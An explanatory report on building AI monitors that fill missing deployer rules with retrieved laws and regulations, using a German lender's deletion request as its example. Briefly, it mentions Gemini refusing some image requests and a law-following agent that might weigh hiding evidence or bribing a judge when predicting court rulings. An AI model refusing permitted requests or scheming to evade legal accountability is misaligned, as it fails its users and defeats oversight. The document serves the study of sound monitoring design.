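# Building an AI monitor's rules from retrieved regulations

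## What a monitor needs, and what happens when no rules are supplied

An AI monitor is an AI system that checks what another AI system does or says against a set of rules. Companies use monitors because language models now work as agents that send emails, move money and edit files, often without a person approving each step. The organisation that deploys the agent, called the deployer, normally writes the rules. Sometimes it writes none, or only a line about the agent's job. The monitor could then search for the laws, regulations and professional standards of the agent's field and use them as provisional rules until the deployer confirms or replaces them. No published study appears to have tested this whole procedure, though researchers have studied many of its steps separately.

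### Monitors, guardrails and specifications

Monitors differ in when they check a system and how they can respond. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, distinguish offline auditing, which checks logs afterwards, from runtime monitoring, which follows a system while it runs. They also build monitors that predict violations and intervene beforehand by changing the agent's inputs or replacing its outputs. A monitor that can block or change an action before it takes effect is a guardrail. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) lists three things a guardrail can do with a proposed action: block it, rewrite it or escalate it. An offline audit comes too late for an action that can't be undone, such as permanently deleting a file.

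Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *GSPR*, write the guardrail's job as a function. It takes a set of policies S and a text x, and returns a verdict y (safe or unsafe) together with c, the policy that the text violates:

(y, c) = G(S, x)

If the text is safe, c is "not applicable". If a user's message is unsafe, the guardrail blocks it and the user gets a refusal. If the model's answer is unsafe, the guardrail rejects it and the model writes another, which goes through the same check.

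The set S normally comes from a specification, the deployer's written statement of what the system may and may not do. A good specification contains sentences that somebody can check against a record of events, such as Alamdari and colleagues' example, "Do not process a transaction above $10,000 without human authorization". *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) quotes a vaguer rule from an existing test for agents, "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill". The test never defined "unsafe", so two careful readers could judge the same action differently and neither could show the other to be wrong.

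A precise specification can still be wrong. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) warns that checking against a wrong specification gives false assurance however powerful the checker is, and recommends that teams review, test and version their specifications as they do their code. This warning matters more for rules that a monitor has found itself, because nobody at the deployer has read them. The deployer may still be held responsible for the result. Alamdari and colleagues point to a 2024 case that held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's false statements.

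### A lender that gives its agent one sentence

Suppose a German lender with some customers in California deploys an agent that can read and change customer accounts, and tells it only to "answer customers and handle their requests". A customer asks the agent to delete all his records.

A guardrail watching the agent has to allow or block the deletion, but the lender has given it no rules about records. Read literally, the agent's job of handling requests includes carrying out this one. Data-protection law gives people a right to erasure, with exceptions, while laws on money laundering and bookkeeping require a bank to keep certain records for years. Which of these laws apply may depend on where the customer lives.

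### Models that judge against a written policy

If the lender had written a policy, current moderation models could have used it directly, but older ones could not have. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that developers train a traditional classifier on thousands of labelled examples of safe and unsafe content. The classifier has to infer the policy from these examples without seeing it, so it must be retrained when the policy changes. Many later guardrails built on language models have categories in their prompt, but the list is fixed. Li and colleagues count 14 categories in Meta's Llama Guard and four in Google's ShieldGemma.

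Policy-conditioned models take the policy as an input each time they run. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard receives a policy and the content to classify, and returns a conclusion with its reasoning. Developers can write the policy themselves or, as OpenAI puts it, "draw from other sources". The design also allows a statute to be used as a source.

*Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a small open model from the chip company NVIDIA that accepts up to three inputs: the user's message (with an image if there is one), the assistant's response, and a custom policy in free-form text. The model labels the message and the response as safe or unsafe and can list the categories violated. On request, it first writes a short chain of reasoning that applies the policy. *AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail built at the bank Capital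 One that comes closer to applying a rulebook. It takes a list of policies and gives a separate verdict, violation or compliance, for each. It writes its reasoning only for the policies it predicts to be hard, which cut the average time per input from 11.6 to 7.5 seconds with no overall loss of accuracy.

A model has to learn to read policies in this way. Li and colleagues trained GSPR on 167 policies from 19 different lists and varied which policies appeared in the prompt, so that memorising one list would not help. On four test sets with policies that were not in its training data, the better version correctly told safe from unsafe 93% of the time and named the right category 80% of the time. Two older guardrails, Llama Guard 3 and GuardReasoner, almost never named the right category. From the outputs, the researchers found that both models could answer only in their own fixed formats,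 whatever policies the prompt contained.

A guardrail can misread a policy even when the policy is in its prompt. *LPG* (2026) describes the task as reading a possibly long document, finding the clauses that apply and basing a verdict on them. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 conversations, each paired with three policies of rising difficulty. The easiest policies had about 16 independent rules. The middle ones had about 29, including exceptions that waive a rule and conditions that tighten one. The hardest recast everything in an invented vocabulary so that a model could not rely on prior knowledge. GPT-5.5, the best overall of the models tested, found the exact set of violated rules in 54.0% of cases with the easiest policies, 35.3% with the middle ones and 12.9% with the hardest.

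Exact agreement is a severe measure, because the average conversation breaks five to seven rules and one mistake fails the case. In the middle group, most models went wrong chiefly on exceptions. They often seized on a phrase that resembled an exception, missed the context that ruled it out, and so waived a rule that still applied. This matters for anyone who wants to give a monitor rules taken from law, because legislation is full of exceptions, including exceptions to the right to erasure. Smaller models did far better when they received one rule at a time with the relevant context already organised. On a measure that gives credit for near misses, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model rose from 23.6% to 52.4%, while GPT-5.5 gained barely a point. A monitor built on a smaller model therefore depends heavily on how well someone has organised its rules beforehand.

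### What a monitor falls back on

A monitor still returns verdicts when the deployer supplies no policy. Nemotron's published prompt template, for example, inserts the deployer's policy if there is one, the deployer's own list of categories if there is no policy, and NVIDIA's default list of 24 categories if there is neither. The default categories include violence, malware, illegal weapons, privacy, unauthorised advice and economic harm.

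None of the 24 settles whether a bank must, may or must not delete a customer's file. The lender's customer has written a polite message about his own data, and a check against that list would most likely pass it as safe. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) reports similar misses in experiments, where Llama Guard 3 and 4 often rated agent runs as safe when the runs clearly violated the policy in force. A monitor built to judge general safety can be poor at judging compliance with a particular rule. Nemotron does reasonably well on finance policies, but only when it has them.

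A maker can also err towards caution. Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier checks the agent's actions and blocks those it judges irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Until the organisation describes that environment, the classifier treats only the working directory and the code repository's configured remote addresses as trusted. It treats every unlisted destination as a possible leak, and any machine with "prod" in its name as a sensitive production system. This causes false positives, which are permitted actions that the classifier wrongly flags. For example, it blocks a push to the company's own source-control account until somebody lists that account. Organisations write their entries, including compliance requirements, in ordinary prose.

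Two details of auto mode are relevant to the lender. First, Claude Code can draft the missing entries from the project's files and the commands in recent sessions, and the user then accepts or discards the draft. This is a small working version of a monitor proposing its own rules for a person to confirm, though it draws on local files rather than law. Second, a user can override many of the blocks by asking for a specific destructive action in plain words. This suits a developer working on his own code, but it would suit the lender badly, because "delete all my records" is a very specific request and record-keeping law doesn't bind the person making it.

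A monitor without rules or built-in categories has to rely on common sense. Test designers rely on it too. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent security and safety and found that most state no checkable requirement. In the lender's case, common sense supports both deleting the data, because they concern the customer, and refusing to delete them, because banks keep records.

### Retrieval

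The monitor's other option is retrieval, which means searching a collection or the web for the missing text and giving the passages it finds to a model. For the deletion request, the monitor might write the query "bank customer asks for erasure of personal data, retention duties, Germany". A search program compares the query with stored passages, either by shared words or by numerical representations of meaning, and ranks the passages by how closely they match. The top result might be Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, which grants the right to erasure and lists its exceptions. The second might be a section of the German Money Laundering Act on how long banks must keep customer-identification records, and the third a law firm's blog post. The program adds these passages to the model's prompt with the question. The model might then answer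 that the lender should keep the identification records until their retention period ends and erase whatever it has no duty or other lawful ground to keep, with a reference for each part. If the Money Laundering Act section had ranked fortieth, the model might never have seen it and could have answered that the lender should delete everything, with a genuine reference to Article 17.

*Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes policy through repeated retrieval. The system starts from a one-sentence description of a subject. It writes search queries, collects the titles and snippets of the top results, extracts short rules from them, merges duplicates and sorts the rules into sections. Then it looks for gaps and searches again. The study covered content moderation, not law, so it tests only part of what a monitor in the lender's position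 would have to do. To measure the effect of a missing policy, the researchers removed one section at a time from an expert-written advertising policy and tried three replacements, including the original text. They scored the results with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of violations caught with the share of flags that were right.

| Section of the policy | Section removed | One-sentence description | Drafted from the web | Written by experts |
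|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | 0.714 | 0.701 | 0.727 | 0.740 |
| Exploitative content | 0.793 | 0.839 | 0.908 | 0.920 |
| Offensive content | 0.714 | 0.679 | 0.786 | 0.893 |
| Finance claims | 0.500 | 0.553 | 0.597 | 0.833 |

The web draft recovered about nine-tenths of the value of the experts' section for exploitative content, but less than a third for finance claims. Wu and colleagues attribute the finance shortfall to the organisation's own compliance wording and disclaimer patterns, which rarely appear on the open web pages that retrieval draws on.

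The system would also need two changes for legal work. It uses search snippets, and a snippet of a statute can easily leave out the exception. When rules conflict, it gives priority to the one with more or better sources, but in law one section of a statute outranks any number of web pages about it.

### Kinds of legal and professional text

A monitor that collects outside texts needs to know who issued each one and whom it binds.

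| Kind of text | Who issues it | Whom it binds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature | Everyone within its scope | The German Banking Act; the California Consumer Privacy Act |
| Regulation | A ministry or agency, under a power that a statute gives it | Everyone within its scope, as law | The rules that California's privacy agency makes under that Act |
| Regulator's guidance | A supervisory authority | Usually nobody directly, but a firm that departs from it should expect to justify itself | The circular on risk management from BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor |
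| Technical standard | A standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization | Those who adopt it or agree to it by contract, or whom a law requires to follow it | ISO/IEC 27001 on information security |
| Professional guideline | A professional association | Rarely anyone by itself, though courts may treat it as evidence of good practice | A medical society's treatment guideline |

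A monitor that sorts texts by title alone can misclassify them. An EU "regulation" such as the GDPR is legislation that applies directly in every member state, so a monitor should group it with statutes. The EU's "regulatory technical standards" for banks sound voluntary, but they become binding law once the European Commission adopts them and they enter into force. The kind of text also affects how strict a rule can be. A statute can support "must not", while guidance often supports only "should not without a reason".

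### The procedure in order

Each step depends on the ones before it. If the lender's monitor picks the wrong country, it will retrieve, date and authenticate the wrong law.

1. Decide whether outside texts should fill the gap at all, and how much authority they should have over the agent.
2. Work out which country's or state's rules apply to the case.
3. Retrieve the relevant texts and estimate what the search has missed.
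4. Check that each text is in force on the as-of date, the date whose law governs the case, which may differ from today's.
5. Keep out false, altered or merely distracting text, with the help of provenance, the record of where a text came from and whether it is unaltered.
6. Turn what remains into checkable rules, which form a provisional rulebook until the deployer confirms them.

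## Whether regulation should fill the gap, and with how much authority

A monitor that has found a statute on bank records still needs a rule for whether to stop the agent, warn somebody or only make a note. Most of the writing on this choice is about agents that obey the law themselves rather than separate systems that check them. The reasons for preferring law to other sources of rules also apply to a monitor, but they don't settle how far to rely on its interpretation of a law that nobody at the deployer has looked at.

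### Why law

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) compare two kinds of agent that are loyal to a principal, the person or organisation that gives them instructions. A law-following agent refuses an illegal action even when its principal orders it. An "AI henchman" treats the law only as a risk to its principal, and breaks it when the gain looks worth the risk. They argue that agents may not follow the law by default, because current training methods don't guarantee that an agent ends up with the aims its developer intended, and because an agent that follows its principal's intentions perfectly will break the law if its principal wants it to. A monitor with legal rules adds a requirement to follow the law from outside the agent.

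The developer's own ethics could also supply a constraint, but people contest values a company has picked. In early 2024, Google's Gemini generated racially diverse soldiers when users asked for German soldiers of 1943, and refused to generate a white couple while generating couples of other races. The incident fed a widespread suspicion that AI products reflect their makers' politics. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that law is a more legitimate constraint in a republic, because elected representatives make it and independent judges interpret it. People also agree far more on what counts as a source of law than on what counts as a source of ethics, and courts exist to settle disputes over what the law means.

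Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, survey the wider field of legal alignment, which looks for ways to build legal rules and legal reasoning into AI systems themselves. Several of their reasons bear directly on a monitor without instructions:

- Lawmaking is at least in principle public. Citizens can read a draft rule and comment on it, while a company's safety specification is often opaque.
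- Legal rules are detailed, because courts have tested them in real disputes.
- The rules differ by role. A bank has duties that a shop doesn't have, and a general list of harms can't express the difference.
- Legislatures and courts keep changing the law, so a monitor that looks it up can follow the changes without retraining.
- Legal institutions often require a decision-maker to give reasons, and somebody can then challenge them.

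The survey also suggests research close to the monitor's task. It proposes filters that use legal sources to decide whether an instruction or action breaks the law, and legal search tools that would let systems in other fields find the rules that apply to them. It reports no experiments on either.

The case is weaker for some laws than for others. O'Keefe and colleagues care most about central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law, and don't ask agents to obey every law perfectly. They think the case is strongest where agents exercise government power, and are unsure when private companies should face such a requirement. A bank's duty to keep identification records is a niche law applied to a private company, so the case is weaker there. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, a report with more than thirty authors, calls law-following AI only "plausibly desirable"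 (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026).

On the other hand, looking up the law helps most when the law is niche. In a comment on O'Keefe's *Law-Following AI 1* (2022), an early statement of the idea, a reader objected that an AI serving human preferences would follow any obviously good law anyway. That may be true of the law against theft, but an agent can't work out from human preferences how many years a German bank must keep a copy of a passport.

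### What law leaves out

Plenty of harmful conduct is lawful. For example, an agent can keep every record correctly and still treat a customer in debt with contempt. Kolt and colleagues accept this and call legal alignment a "lower bound" that other methods must build on. The lender's monitor should therefore keep its general safety categories when it adds rules from law.

Law can also be stricter than anyone wants. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that obeys the speed limit during a medical emergency. Legislators wrote most rules expecting only partial enforcement, so a monitor that catches every technical breach would enforce them more fully than legislators expected. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that an agent should sometimes be free to run some legal risk, but they don't say how much. A monitor can't sensibly decide how much legal risk a bank should run, so it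 has a reason to pass minor and doubtful breaches to a person.

Another difficulty is that regulations address banks, doctors and employers, not software. This is less of a problem for the lender, because the record-keeping duty binds the lender itself and the monitor only has to work out whether the agent's action would put the lender in breach. Where no such duty exists, Kolt and colleagues suggest that an agent follow the rules that would bind a human in its place. Recent AI laws in California and New York similarly describe certain risks as conduct that would be a crime if a human committed it. O'Keefe and colleagues want legislatures to go further and impose duties on agents directly, without giving them rights. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines that proposal and looks for existing analogues, including one in Spanish law.

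Treating software as if it were human works badly for rules that depend on intent, because it is unclear what an agent's intent would be. Scale is also a problem, because lawmakers didn't have billions of small automated decisions in mind, and a monitor that judges one action at a time could miss a harm that arises only from thousands of actions together.

### Who decides what a rule means

Legal texts are often ambiguous, so a monitor has to interpret them before applying them. Kolt and colleagues answer that every rule in ordinary language has this problem, including the rules AI companies write, and that law at least has precedent, accepted methods of reading statutes, and courts to help resolve it. This reply works as a comparison between law and company policy, but it helps a monitor less, because the monitor must decide within seconds and can't wait for a court to rule.

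O'Keefe and colleagues discuss two ways for an agent to interpret the law. It could rely on its own reading, but an agent that acts on very unusual conclusions could destabilise the legal order. Or it could predict how a court would decide, which ties its judgment to a human authority. Prediction fails for rules that rarely reach a court. It also needs limits, because an agent might otherwise factor in its chances of hiding evidence or bribing a judge. For a monitor, prediction still seems safer. A prediction also comes with a degree of confidence, which the monitor can use to decide whether to act or ask.

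The same article warns that if one judge could change the interpretation that all law-following agents use, that judge's mistakes would spread at once. It suggests using panels of randomly chosen judges instead. A popular monitor would create a similar problem, since a single misreading of a banking statute would affect every lender that uses it. An industry can reduce this risk by agreeing on an interpretation beforehand, as firms have done for derivatives reporting.

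Kolt and colleagues hold that a well-aligned system must not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They find other cases harder, such as a tax law that hurts a minority with too little political power to change it. A system that picks which laws to follow would weaken the equal application of law, and they suggest international human rights as a possible check on domestic law. Both groups of scholars also base their argument on the legitimacy of democratic lawmaking. The decrees a monitor retrieves from an authoritarian government lack that legitimacy, even if the deployer faces real penalties for ignoring them.

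Finally, the law doesn't specify what the deployer wants. The lender may want a human to approve every account closure, though no statute requires it. *Law-Following AI* answers that law should work as a side constraint, meaning that the agent remains loyal to its principal within the bounds of the law. On this view, rules drawn from law can exclude some of the agent's options but can't determine which of the remaining ones it should take.

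This suggests that a text the monitor has found may narrow what the agent does but should not widen it. If the lender had forbidden its agent to delete anything, Article 17 of the GDPR would be a reason to alert a person to the customer's request, but not a reason for the agent to start deleting.

The deployer can also replace some provisional rules more freely than others. It can drop a guideline that it never had to follow. It can correct the monitor's reading of a statute but cannot waive the statute.

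### What AI developers tell their models

Developers publish documents on how their models should behave, and these could have settled what a model does when nobody has given it rules. Kolt and colleagues report that OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) required compliance with applicable laws. In it, OpenAI also promised to be open about significantly adapting a model's behaviour because of local laws. That promise covers changes OpenAI makes itself, not laws that a model looks up and adopts during a task.

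OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* asks models to use good judgment in situations that their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of the five values is care, which includes following relevant social and professional norms. The summary also says that OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within both. Context helps the model understand what they want.

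None of the three is a legislature, so in this scheme a statute that a monitor has found would most naturally count as evidence of what the developer wants. A German lender, for example, presumably wants to obey German banking law. Because the statute is only evidence, the monitor can reasonably base a provisional rule on it, but has reason to withdraw the rule if the lender explains that the monitor has misunderstood its business.

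In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the two versions of the spec similar in philosophy and in practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. A request to delete bank records is a hard case because two bodies of law conflict over it.

Kolt and colleagues report that the original 2023 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, and that the 2026 revision does not incorporate such texts. They cite both versions as incorporating legal principles. The original contained values that could conflict and gave little guidance on resolving those conflicts, a problem the revision tries to correct.

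Documents like these can make a model inclined to respect the law, but they don't specify details such as how long a bank must keep a file. The deployer of a monitor therefore still has to decide how much authority to give a rule the monitor finds.

### Four ways to use a rule the monitor has found

The options differ in what happens to the agent's action while the rule is still unconfirmed.

| Option | What happens to the customer's deletion request | Main weakness |
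|---|---|---|
| Ask the deployer | The monitor holds the deletion and sends the lender the question with the relevant passages | Somebody qualified has to answer, and soon |
| Adopt provisionally | The monitor blocks deletion of identification records until the lender confirms or replaces the rule | A misread rule affects every customer until somebody notices |
| Advise only | The monitor shows the agent or an employee the rule, and they decide | The agent may ignore the warning |
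| Record only | The deletion goes ahead and the monitor logs a possible breach | The log can't bring the records back |

Agency law, which governs people who act for others, gives some support to asking for clarification. Kolt and colleagues note that an agent can have a duty to seek it from its principal, and they propose testing how often AI assistants do so. For the lender, asking would often be practical because the GDPR normally gives a company a month to respond to an erasure request, but there would be no time to ask about a payment that must clear in seconds.

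A monitor can vary its response, guided first by the kind of text it retrieves and then by whether the action can be undone. A clear statute can justify a provisional block, while a nonbinding professional guideline usually justifies only advice. Recording may be enough for an action that is easy to correct, such as sending a customer a slightly wrong form, but not for a deletion.

The monitor also can't enforce every duty by blocking actions. The right to erasure, for example, requires the lender to act, so the monitor has to request or recommend that action.

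### Choosing by expected cost

A calculation shows how the choice depends on the monitor's confidence. Let p be the chance that an action breaks an applicable rule. Suppose a missed violation carries a loss of 100, a wrong block a loss of 10, and a question to the deployer a loss of 2. Only the ratios between these losses matter.

If the monitor allows the action and records it, the expected loss is 100p. If it blocks, the loss is 10(1 − p), because a block does harm only when the action was permitted. If it asks, the loss is 2 whatever the answer.

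| p | Allow and record | Block | Ask | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 95 | 0.5 | 2 | Block |
| 0.70 | 70 | 3 | 2 | Ask |
| 0.01 | 1 | 9.9 | 2 | Allow and record |

Asking a person has the lowest expected loss when p, the probability that an action is a violation, is between 0.02 and 0.8. Below that range the monitor should allow the action, and above it the monitor should block. If nobody can answer, the monitor should block whenever p is above 1/11 (about 0.09). This threshold is low because a missed violation is assumed to be ten times as bad as a wrong block.

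If the agent heeds a fixed share of the monitor's warnings, right or wrong, the expected loss from advising always lies between the losses from allowing and blocking, so advising is never better than both. Advising becomes worthwhile when the recipient knows something the monitor doesn't and heeds correct warnings more often than mistaken ones. An experienced bank employee might meet that condition, but an agent with the same information as the monitor probably wouldn't.

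The losses are assumptions, and changing them can change the monitor's best choice. If deleting the wrong file has a loss of 1,000, the monitor should ask even at p = 0.01, because the expected loss is 10 for allowing the deletion and 9.9 for blocking it, both more than the loss from asking. If instead a question delays urgent work enough to raise the loss from asking above about 9, asking is not the best choice at any p.

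The calculation also assumes that the deployer always answers correctly. If a tired reviewer approves one violation in twenty, the expected loss from asking is 2 + 5p. At p = 0.7 that is 5.5, compared with 3 for blocking. A monitor that asks too many questions can itself cause such mistakes, since people who see hundreds of requests a day tend to stop reading them.

The hardest number to obtain is p. The monitor could be wrong about which country's law applies, whether it has found every relevant text, whether the text is in force, whether it is genuine and what it means. If the monitor is 95% sure of each of these five points, and the errors are independent, it should be only about 77% sure of all five. Under the assumed losses, that drop means the monitor should ask instead of block. Given the SafePyramid results, few monitors will be 95% reliable at interpreting the text.

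A model can state a probability when asked, but the figure means little until someone compares it with outcomes. The lender could use the record-only option to make that comparison, letting the monitor log its verdicts for some weeks without acting on them and having a lawyer review a sample. If the lawyer finds a real violation in 60 of 100 cases to which the monitor gave a p of 0.9, the lender should treat that 0.9 as 0.6. The lender would need to exclude irreversible actions from the trial or have a person approve them.

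### Who answers for a wrongly adopted rule

A wrong rule can harm people in two ways. If it requires the lender to keep records that the law doesn't, the lender refuses to erase data that the customer had a right to have erased. If it omits a real duty, the lender destroys files that it had to keep. In both cases the customer or the regulator will normally hold the lender responsible, as the passenger in the Air Canada case did with the airline. The monitor can't be held liable, because AI systems are not legal persons and have no money of their own.

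Kolt and colleagues write that designing a system to comply with the law "does not absolve its developer or user of responsibility". They define legal alignment in terms of how systems behave, and leave the question of who pays for harm mainly to ordinary regulation and liability law.

How the law should divide responsibility is still under discussion. O'Keefe and colleagues list duties that legislators could place on those who develop, possess, deploy or use an agent. A developer might owe reasonable care to make the agent law-following, while a deployer might be strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of carelessness. They also report proposals to treat the principal like an employer, who is liable for wrongs employees commit at work. They doubt that liability after the event is enough where the stakes are high, since victims may struggle to detect a breach or prove what caused it,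 and a company may be unable to pay.

These proposals mostly concern agents that break the law. They barely cover a monitor that blocks a lawful action because it has misread a statute. The monitor's supplier may share the loss if its contract with the lender provides for that. The lender's position would be stronger if it could show who confirmed each rule and when, and if it never counted silence as confirmation.

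Using a monitor might also count in a company's favour. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) predict that AI systems will take over many compliance tasks, such as tracking changes in the law and translating requirements into internal procedures. They propose that regulators approve certain systems and reward firms that use them properly. Such a firm might face fewer inspections or enjoy a rebuttable presumption of compliance, meaning the authorities treat it as compliant unless somebody proves otherwise. Or a statute might accept proper use as conclusive proof of reasonable care, which would rule out negligence claims. The nearest existing parallel they give is the EU's AI Act, which lets companies rely on approved codes of practice to demonstrate compliance.

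Under the proposal, a firm would lose its protection if it gave the system incomplete or misleading information, or knowingly manipulated it into a favourable verdict. The system should resist such manipulation. Regulators would need confidence that it achieves the intended results in practice, and they should make sure several suppliers compete.

This is a proposal for future law, and it wouldn't cover the lender's monitor as it stands, because the paper is about systems that a regulator has examined and approved. This monitor picked its own rules from texts it found. O'Keefe and Frazier also sketch a standard for a different tool, which decides whether a law on exporting AI models applies to a given model. Their illustrative limits are 1% for false positives, 1% for false negatives and $10,000 per evaluation, and the tool would also provide a readable summary for human review. A regulator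 would presumably want comparable figures before trusting a monitor's provisional rulebook.

Until then, the monitor's log is ordinary evidence that can help either side. If it shows that the monitor held the deletion, sent the lender a query and followed the answer, it supports a claim of reasonable care. But an entry showing that the monitor flagged a probable breach and still allowed the deletion may help a regulator argue that the lender could have known.

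## Deciding which country's rules apply

Each country has its own law on bank records, so a monitor has to decide which country's law to look up. If it picks the wrong country, the later steps won't reveal the mistake. It could find a Californian statute, confirm that the statute is in force, read it correctly, and still give a wrong verdict on a customer in Munich.

### Which court and which law

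Lawyers call this subject conflict of laws, or private international law. It separates jurisdiction, meaning which court may hear a dispute, from applicable law, meaning which country's rules decide it. A German court, for example, can decide a case under Californian law. In the EU, the Brussels I Recast regulation covers jurisdiction, and the Rome I regulation covers the law that governs contracts. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) argues that an AI system must be able to distinguish jurisdiction from applicable law before it can handle a cross-border case. A monitor mainly needs to know the applicable law, but the court also matters if the monitor tries to predict how a judge would rule.

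Rome I lets the parties to a contract choose its law, within limits that protect consumers. If the parties to the loan contract choose German law, that helps the monitor find the rules on interest, notice and default, but it helps little with data protection, money laundering or banking supervision, because those laws set their own scope and a contract can't override them. The GDPR, for example, covers data processing by a company's EU offices wherever the customer lives. Because a single deletion can fall under three areas of law, with different countries' rules applying in each, the monitor should work out which areas an action falls under and then read the scope clause of each law in those areas.

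### Facts that connect a case to a country

The facts themselves come from the deployer's records, and Kolt and colleagues suggest location data, account information and contracts as sources. A workable procedure has four steps:

1. List the connecting facts: where the deployer has its offices, where the user lives, where the action takes effect, which licences the deployer holds and which law the contract names.
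2. Mark each fact as known, inferred or missing, and note the record it came from.
3. Work out the verdict for every plausible value of each inferred or missing fact.
4. If the verdict is the same for all of them, carry on. If it changes, the fact is decisive and the monitor should ask for it.

The third step keeps the number of questions down. Suppose the agent wants to email a loan offer to somebody who once asked for a quote but has neither agreed to advertising nor objected to it. German law generally requires consent beforehand, while US federal law generally allows such emails until the recipient opts out. The file doesn't show where the person lives. Say the monitor puts the chance of a violation at 0.95 for a person in Germany and 0.01 for one in California, and considers both equally likely:

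p = 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.48

With the losses assumed earlier, asking has the lowest expected loss at that value of p. The answer moves p to 0.95 or 0.01, and the monitor can then block or allow. The question is also easy to answer, because any employee who can reach the person can find out where they live, whereas judging whether the email is legal takes a lawyer.

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) applies a similar standard to legal chatbots. In one example, a tenant writes that the landlord won't repair the heat. An answer that gives a single deadline for everybody fails, and a bare refusal to discuss housing law also fails on one count. The good answer explains that the deadline depends on the jurisdiction, the lease, the date of notice and the forum. A monitor's query to the deployer should name the missing fact just as specifically.

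### What models assume when nobody names a country

When an address is missing, a monitor might guess the country from the language of the message. Wang and Suresh (2026) tested whether models do this in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, an audit from Brown University. They wrote 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", and removed every country, statute and agency name. Two of the prompts, on personal data protection and financial consumer protection, cover matters that a lender's monitor would face.

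Seven models, four from American developers and three from Chinese ones, answered each prompt in English and in Chinese under three conditions: no added system prompt, an instruction to be helpful and concise, and an instruction to give only one answer. This produced 2,520 answers. A bilingual annotator, who couldn't see which model had written each answer, labelled it by the country whose institutions it relied on. An answer that cited the IRS, for example, counted as American. A second person relabelled 150 of the answers and agreed with the first on 83.3%.

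The percentages below pool all seven models. "No single country" covers answers that compared several countries or stayed general.

| System prompt | English question, US rules | English question, no single country | Chinese question, Chinese rules | Chinese question, no single country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 71.7% | 51.0% | 47.9% |
| Be helpful | 25.2% | 73.3% | 45.2% | 53.1% |
| Give one answer | 74.5% | 8.8% | 53.3% | 43.3% |

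When questions were in English, the models were mostly cautious unless the prompt demanded one answer, in which case three-quarters of the answers assumed US rules. About half of the answers to Chinese questions assumed Chinese rules, whatever the prompt. The question's language mattered more than the developer's home country. When the prompt demanded one answer, Chinese developers' models applied US rules to 81.1% of the English questions, compared with 69.6% for American developers' models. The effect of language was in the same direction for all seven models under every condition.

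A guardrail that must return "safe" or "unsafe", much like a model under the third condition, can't indicate that the answer depends on the country. Its output format should therefore include a third value for "country unknown". Wang and Suresh similarly recommend that chatbots either ask for the user's location or specify at the start which country the answer covers, but they didn't test either remedy.

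The audit can't show how often a monitor would choose the wrong country in practice, because the prompts were bare phrases with no customer file, contract or licence. A model that guesses from language when it has nothing else might well use an address when it has one. The study also can't separate the effect of language from differences in the translated wording or from hidden instructions that providers add, and it covers only English and Chinese. German would be an interesting case because it is an official language in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, so the language alone wouldn't identify the country.

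### Mixing up the rules of several countries

Even when a model knows which countries are involved, it can attach a rule to the wrong one. In *CROSSLEX*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this with the laws of China, Germany and California, the last two being where the lender has customers. They chose 55 legal issues from contract, consumer, criminal, family and labour law and wrote seven sets of facts for each, with no hint of the country. In one case a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. Under Chinese law the contract may depend on a guardian's ratification, under Californian law the minor may be able to cancel it, and under German law it may need a legal representative's consent or later approval.

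The 6,149 questions come in three forms. The first names one country and asks for the outcome there. The second offers combinations of outcomes for all three countries, and one combination is entirely correct. The third gives a pool of outcomes and asks the model to assign one to each country. Scores are the percentage of questions a model got entirely right.

| Model | One named country | Pick the right combination | Match outcomes to countries |
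|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 86.9 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8 | 99.6 | 71.8 |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6 | 98.1 | 43.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 99.1 | 40.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.1 | 97.0 | 27.6 |

The first two columns probably overstate the models' ability. A question entered the test only if GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro all agreed on the answer and the supporting law, which removed many of the questions that models find hard. Legal reviewers then checked the remaining questions. The same filter makes the third column puzzling, because newer models from all three families failed more than half of the matching questions. Some of the failures may come from the way the test posed or scored the matching task. But the gap between Claude and Gemini is too wide to ignore, given that both answer almost perfectly when asked about one country's law at a time.

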